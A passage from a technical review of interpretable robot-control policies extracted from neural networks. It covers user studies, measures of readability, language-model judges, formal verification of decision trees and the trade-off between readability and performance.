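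The network recalculates the middle level's two numbers at every step, without start or stop conditions, so this level also isn't a set of options. The numbers work like a slider between caution and speed. For the delivery robot, the slider might move toward caution at the door, but it wouldn't show that the robot was waiting for a gap in order to cross.

A stronger test would keep the lidar readings fixed and change only the slider, because the final network also receives the lidar code directly and could have learned to ignore the slider. If the robot stays farther from obstacles when an experimenter raises the safety value, the label is at least partly accurate. People who haven't seen the slider could also watch random moments from many runs and judge whether the robot should favour safety or speed.

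## Whether the extracted rules can be read, checked and used

People extract rules for purposes such as predicting what a robot will do, ruling out dangerous commands or finding faults in the original network. Rules that earn a high return and closely match the original network may not serve any of these purposes.

### Calculating an action by hand

Paleja and colleagues tested how well people can follow their Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs), which have short linear formulas in the leaves. In an online survey, they showed 34 people three driving policies: a tree, a tree written out as a paragraph, and a neural network. The paragraph listed the conditions and then the action for each leaf. Three times per policy, participants received a set of input values and calculated the two outputs, acceleration and lane change, giving six answers per policy.

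The participants were more accurate with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05). They also worked faster with the tree and the paragraph, and rated both more interpretable on a 13-item questionnaire (p < 0.001 for time and ratings). The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly. The pattern was the same for two driving tasks, the multi-lane ring and a simulated stretch of the I-94 highway in Michigan.

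People didn't improve with practice. They were fastest and most accurate on the first attempt, perhaps because they got tired later or the first questions were easier. A picture of the traffic situation didn't help either. However, each person did only one driving task, either with or without the picture, so an even split would put only eight or nine people in each of the four groups, too few to detect a moderate effect.

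Unsurprisingly, people found the tree easier to use than the network, partly because it requires less arithmetic. The smallest network that Paleja and colleagues trained for the I-94 task has 19 inputs and 46 parameters, which is consistent with a single hidden layer of two neurons. Calculating its two outputs by hand takes 42 multiplications. A four-leaf tree with two features per formula takes two comparisons and four multiplications.

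Participants can also calculate an output without understanding it. They may correctly work out a steering command of 0.12, for example, without knowing whether it is a small correction or a swerve. Paleja and colleagues warn that a continuous output such as a steering angle may mean little to end users and may need further processing. In a harder test, people would predict what the car will do if the gap ahead shrinks, or try to find a fault that the experimenter has planted in the tree.

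The study doesn't establish how large a tree can be and still be readable. Paleja and colleagues say that the relationship between interpretability, tree depth and the number of features per formula is unclear. The task in their study might stay fairly easy even with a large tree, because a person follows only one path at a time. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves has 1,023 tests, but a single decision uses only ten of them. A person could therefore calculate any action without understanding the overall strategy.

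### Running time and program size

Most papers count parameters or nodes instead of asking people, which mixes up the effort of reading a whole policy with the effort of calculating one action by hand. In their 2025 comparison of distilled policies, Kohler and colleagues estimate the two separately, following a distinction by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. They use the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading it, and the time a computer needs to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of calculating it by hand.

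Both measures depend on how someone has written the program, so Kohler and colleagues first rewrite every policy as plain Python, without loops or operations on whole arrays. Their linear policy for Mountain Car then becomes three scores, with position x and velocity v:

left = 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
neither = −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
right = −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The car takes the action with the highest score. Before this rewriting, small and large policies of the same kind ran at almost the same speed. Afterwards, the larger ones took longer. Trees were faster than neural networks, but networks could take up fewer bytes than trees with a similar number of parameters. Whether trees or networks count as more readable therefore depends on whether readability is measured by speed or by size in bytes.

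Kohler and colleagues provide only indirect evidence about human understanding, because they didn't test people. They point out that their results agree with older user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations and their judgments varied with model size. Those studies were about classifiers in fields such as medicine and biology, not robots.

Operations that are easy for a computer can also be hard for a person. Multiplying two numbers is about as easy as comparing them for a processor, but harder for a person. Replacing "s[1]" with "velocity" makes a program easier to read but longer in bytes. Neither measure includes the work of interpreting the three scores. At the bottom of the valley, where x is about −0.5, the program chooses "left" if v is below −0.009. Otherwise it chooses "right" until v reaches about 0.067, just under the top speed of 0.07. This is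 roughly the familiar rule of pushing in the direction of motion, but seeing this takes some algebra.

### Language models as judges

The *ORCAID* experiments used six language models, including Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, to judge readability. Each judge was given a description of the task and two sets of rules, labelled Model A and Model B, but not the returns the rules achieved. It scored each set from 1 to 5 on 15 questions and then picked a winner. The questions included whether the regions correspond to physical behaviour and how easily an engineer could trace a failure. The table shows the average scores.

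| Task | ORCAID | CART tree | ORCAID | Cubist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, continuous | 4.3 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Pendulum | 4.0 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| LunarLander | 3.6 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Inverted pendulum | 4.5 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 3.9 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Reacher | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Swimmer | 4.3 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Hopper | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
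| Half-cheetah | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

All six judges preferred *ORCAID* to both the tree and Cubist on the first seven tasks. The results were weaker on the two legged robots, where readable rules are hardest to get. The judges split evenly in both comparisons on Hopper. On half-cheetah they split evenly between *ORCAID* and the tree, but *ORCAID* kept its advantage over Cubist.

The scores are hard to interpret as measurements. On half-cheetah, *ORCAID*'s rules scored 2.6 when shown with a tree and 3.5 when shown with Cubist's rules. If the judges saw the same *ORCAID* rules both times, the score depended heavily on the model used for comparison. *ORCAID* was always Model A, so a preference for whichever model came first could have helped it, and swapping the labels would test this. Several questions are also directly about the number of regions or parameters, so the scores partly repeat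 the size count. The paper leaves a comparison with human judgments to future work.

One verdict can be checked against the rules themselves. A judge praised *ORCAID*'s four Pendulum rules for dividing the task into "physically meaningful regimes". The inputs are the coordinates x and y of the pole's tip and its angular velocity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling covers each feature's full range, a pole standing upright and still has x = 1, y = 0.5 and an angular velocity of 0.5. The rule for this state gives

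torque = −1.11 × 1 − 1.04 × 0.5 − 1.41 × 0.5 + 3.47 ≈ 1.1.

That is more than half the maximum torque of 2, although a balanced pole needs none. Once the push has the pole turning at about 0.5 radians per second, another rule takes over and applies a torque of −1.2. The policy therefore pushes back and forth near balance, which the judge's explanation omits. An engineer would want to know this before running the rules on a motor.

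### Checking a tree's outputs

A tree is also useful because a program can check every action the tree could output, even if it is too large for a person to read. Paleja and colleagues give the example of an engineer who wants to confirm that a car never accelerates at more than 5 m/s² when a person is within 5 metres.

With axis-aligned tests, each leaf covers a box. The program starts at the root, where every feature can have any value, and narrows one feature's range at each test. At a leaf, it calculates the largest output by setting each feature to the end of its range that raises the formula most. Suppose a leaf covers distances from 0 to 5 metres and speeds from 0 to 10 m/s, and its formula is

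acceleration = 0.4 × distance − 0.3 × speed + 1.

The largest value is 0.4 × 5 − 0 + 1 = 3, so this leaf passes. Checking all the leaves takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. MSVIPER's navigation tree for obstacle avoidance has 411 nodes and 213 features, so the check would need fewer than 100,000 steps, which a computer completes almost instantly. The same question about a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method answers it quickly for every large network.

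Paleja and colleagues also want to find the smallest input change that would push the output outside an allowed range. The program measures how far the current state is from every leaf with a forbidden output. The printed formula wrongly uses the smallest change needed in any one feature, when all the features have to reach the leaf's box. If reaching a forbidden leaf requires changing the speed by 0.1 and the distance by 2, the formula should give 2, not 0.1. Correcting it doesn't make the check slower.

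Oblique splits make the check harder. The leaves cover slanted regions instead of boxes, so the checking program can't set each feature independently and has to solve a small optimisation problem, a linear program, for every leaf. This is still manageable, but the simple linear-time method no longer applies.

Kohler and colleagues measured how long it takes to check small ReLU networks. They generated 500 random questions per task about whether any state in a certain range leads to an action in a certain range. In LunarLander, a useful question is whether the policy could ever push toward the ground when the lander is already close to it. Checking time grew exponentially with network size, as they measured it. They didn't time the trees, because trees need different software, which would have made the comparison unfair. The experiment therefore supports keeping networks small, but doesn't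 show how much faster it would be to check a tree.

### Proving that a robot is safe

A decision tree can pass every check on its outputs and still cause a crash. Suppose a car has the rule "if an obstacle is closer than 10 metres, brake at 5 m/s²". A program can confirm that the tree gives this command whenever the condition is met. But a car travelling at speed v needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, which is 10 metres at 10 m/s and 22.5 metres at 15 m/s. At the higher speed, the car hits the obstacle even though it follows the rule. Proving safety therefore requires the car's equations of motion as well as the tree. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 3 m/s², the car needs 16.7 metres to stop from 10 m/s, so a proof for dry roads no longer applies.

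One way to prove safety is to find a set of safe states that the robot can never leave. Take the balancing robot from before, whose deviation x follows

next x = 1.2x + u,

and a tree with three leaves:

- If x is above 0.1, u = −0.2.
- If x is below −0.1, u = 0.2.
- Otherwise, u = 0.

Suppose that any deviation between −0.5 and 0.5 is safe. From a safe state, the next deviation is between −0.08 and 0.4 in the first leaf, between −0.4 and 0.08 in the second, and between −0.12 and 0.12 in the third. Every safe state therefore leads to another safe state. These three calculations show that a robot that starts in a safe state stays safe for a run of any length, which no number of test runs could show.

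The proof also holds if deviations grow by up to 40% per step instead of 20%, because 1.4 × 0.5 − 0.2 is exactly 0.5. At 50%, the next deviation can reach 0.55 and the proof fails. An engineer can therefore state how wrong the model may be before the guarantee fails.

Finding such a set is much harder for a robot with many joints. The alternative is to take all possible starting states and calculate, step by step, where they can lead. Whenever the set of states crosses a threshold, the program has to split it and follow each part under a different rule. If every part splits in two at each step, there are about 10^15 parts after 50 steps. To keep the calculation manageable, the program has to merge parts into larger, simpler shapes. These include states that the robot can't reach, so the program may report dangers that don't exist.

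Bastani and colleagues checked decision trees extracted with VIPER, both with and without a model of the environment. For Atari Pong, they needed only the tree to prove that small changes in its seven input features don't alter its action. For CartPole, which has four features, they also needed the equations of motion to prove that the tree keeps the system stable. For toy Pong, they used the tree and the rules of the game to find starting positions from which the paddle misses the ball. These tasks are all much smaller than controlling a walking robot, and the *ORCAID* paper leaves combining its rules with models of the environment to future work.

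For larger tasks, experimenters usually count failures in test runs. Paleja and colleagues did this in the I-94 task, where a car must join a crowded highway and leave at the last exit. The simulator brakes hard to prevent collisions, so they counted any braking above 10 m/s² as a collision. The table shows average returns and total failures over ten runs.

| Policy | Parameters | Return | Collisions | Unsafe lane changes |
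|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 2 leaves, 1 feature per formula | 15 | 879 | 0 | 14 |
| Tree, 2 leaves, 2 features | 23 | 900 | 0 | 7 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, 1 feature | 33 | 859 | 0 | 30 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, 2 features | 49 | 911 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree, 8 leaves, 1 feature | 69 | 872 | 0 | 9 |
| Small network | 46 | 907 | 0 | 13 |
| Medium network | 862 | 901 | 0 | 0 |
| Large network | 71,426 | 897 | 1 | 3 |

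The small network had the second-highest return but made 13 unsafe lane changes, so the return alone wouldn't have revealed the danger. Although a person could easily read all five trees, four of them also made unsafe lane changes. Even the best tree's record is limited evidence of safety, because a policy that makes no unsafe lane change in ten runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 26% per run at the 95% confidence level.

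### Using rules to find faults in the teacher

Developers can also use extracted rules to improve the network they came from. Roth and colleagues did this indirectly when they repaired navigation trees by changing individual leaves. *ORCAID* instead uses rules to test the teacher, on the assumption that a robot should behave similarly in situations that are mirror images of each other:

1. The program picks one or two extracted rules and up to four features.
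2. It reverses the signs of those features' weights in the rules' conditions, which moves each rule to a different part of the state space. The output formulas stay the same.
3. The teacher controls the robot, but the mirrored rule overrides it whenever the rule's condition holds.
4. The program compares the return with the teacher's own return. A statistical test that allows for many comparisons decides whether an improvement is significant.

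If the override raises the return, the teacher was making poor decisions in that region. The experiment used 50 random choices of rules and features for each of four mirroring strategies. It excluded Pendulum and Mountain Car because the teachers there were already optimal.

*ORCAID*'s advantage over CART trees is clear on the inverted double pendulum but small or absent on the other robots. On the double pendulum, 38% of attempts with *ORCAID*'s rules found a significant improvement, compared with none for the trees. The rates for *ORCAID* and the trees were 92% and 89% on Hopper, 61% and 56% on Swimmer, and 14% and 19% on half-cheetah. Neither method found any improvement on Reacher. The largest gains were modest, at 5.0% on the double pendulum, 4.2% on Swimmer and 2.9% on half-cheetah.

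A surrogate doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. In a more detailed version of the experiment, the researchers started with the smallest surrogates and moved to larger ones only if they found no improvement. On Hopper, surrogates with two rules were enough in 67% of cases when the program mirrored one rule along one feature. The success rates for larger surrogates in this version should be treated with some caution, because testing each extra size adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%.

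The improvements don't prove that the teacher missed a symmetry, because a mirrored rule is often just a different rule that applies in a different region. For example, a balancing robot might have the rule "if the angle is above 0.1, torque = −2 × angle − 0.3". At an angle of 0.2, the torque is −0.7, so the mirror-image torque at −0.2 should be 0.7. Keeping the formula unchanged gives only 0.1, because the constant should also have changed sign. *ORCAID*'s formulas for Swimmer contain constants as large as −1.4. The features also run from 0 to 1, so reversing a weight's sign reflects the region about 0 instead of about the middle of the range.

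The measured gains are still real. A developer can leave the successful override in place or retrain the network on recorded runs that follow it. An experimenter could check whether mirroring matters by repeating the test with the original rules and with random rules that cover regions of the same size.

### Whether readable policies perform worse

Some researchers argue that policies can be readable without performing worse. Kohler and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that a small oblique tree can solve any maze with continuous positions optimally. They object that being a tree doesn't make a policy readable, but the proof shows that a compact policy can be enough. The I-94 results support the same view. The best tree's return of 911 was nearly the same as the small network's 907, and the tree made no unsafe lane changes. However, the other four trees would have been poor choices. On a second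 simulated highway, I-280 in California, trees with two or eight leaves and two features per formula had significantly higher returns than all three networks.

Simplicity can even improve performance. On the continuous version of Mountain Car, a tree with only one test outscored its teacher. Kohler and colleagues found that policies needed at least a certain level of readability, by their measures, to solve Pong, and that a tree offered the best combination of readability and return. In LunarLander, a small neural network offered the best combination, and simplifying policies lowered the return only past a certain point.

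Results differ in larger tasks. None of the distilled policies that Kohler and colleagues tested solved Seaquest, which has 180 features in their version. Some relatively compact policies did solve half-cheetah, which has 17 features, but the passing score was lenient for some of the robots. For Hopper, the researchers lowered it from the usual 3,800 to 2,000 because they considered the original too strict. *ORCAID*'s rules for Hopper and half-cheetah performed worse than the teacher, even though they were already too long to read easily.

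Kohler and colleagues also trained a model to predict, from facts about each task, how readable the best policies would be. The number of state features was the most important predictor of both running time (81% of the total importance) and program size (36%). This fits the other evidence, but the study had only 16 tasks, and those with the most features were all Atari games, so the model can't separate the effect of having many features from other difficulties of those games.

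The two sides' claims partly differ, because the maze proof establishes that a good small policy exists, while particular methods failed to find one on Seaquest and Hopper. A small tree that controls Hopper perfectly might still exist, but a designer who needs a controller now can only use the rules that existing methods produce. For driving tasks with about 20 well-chosen features, those rules can already match a network's performance. For legged robots, the designer usually has to accept a lower return or a rule set too large to read.
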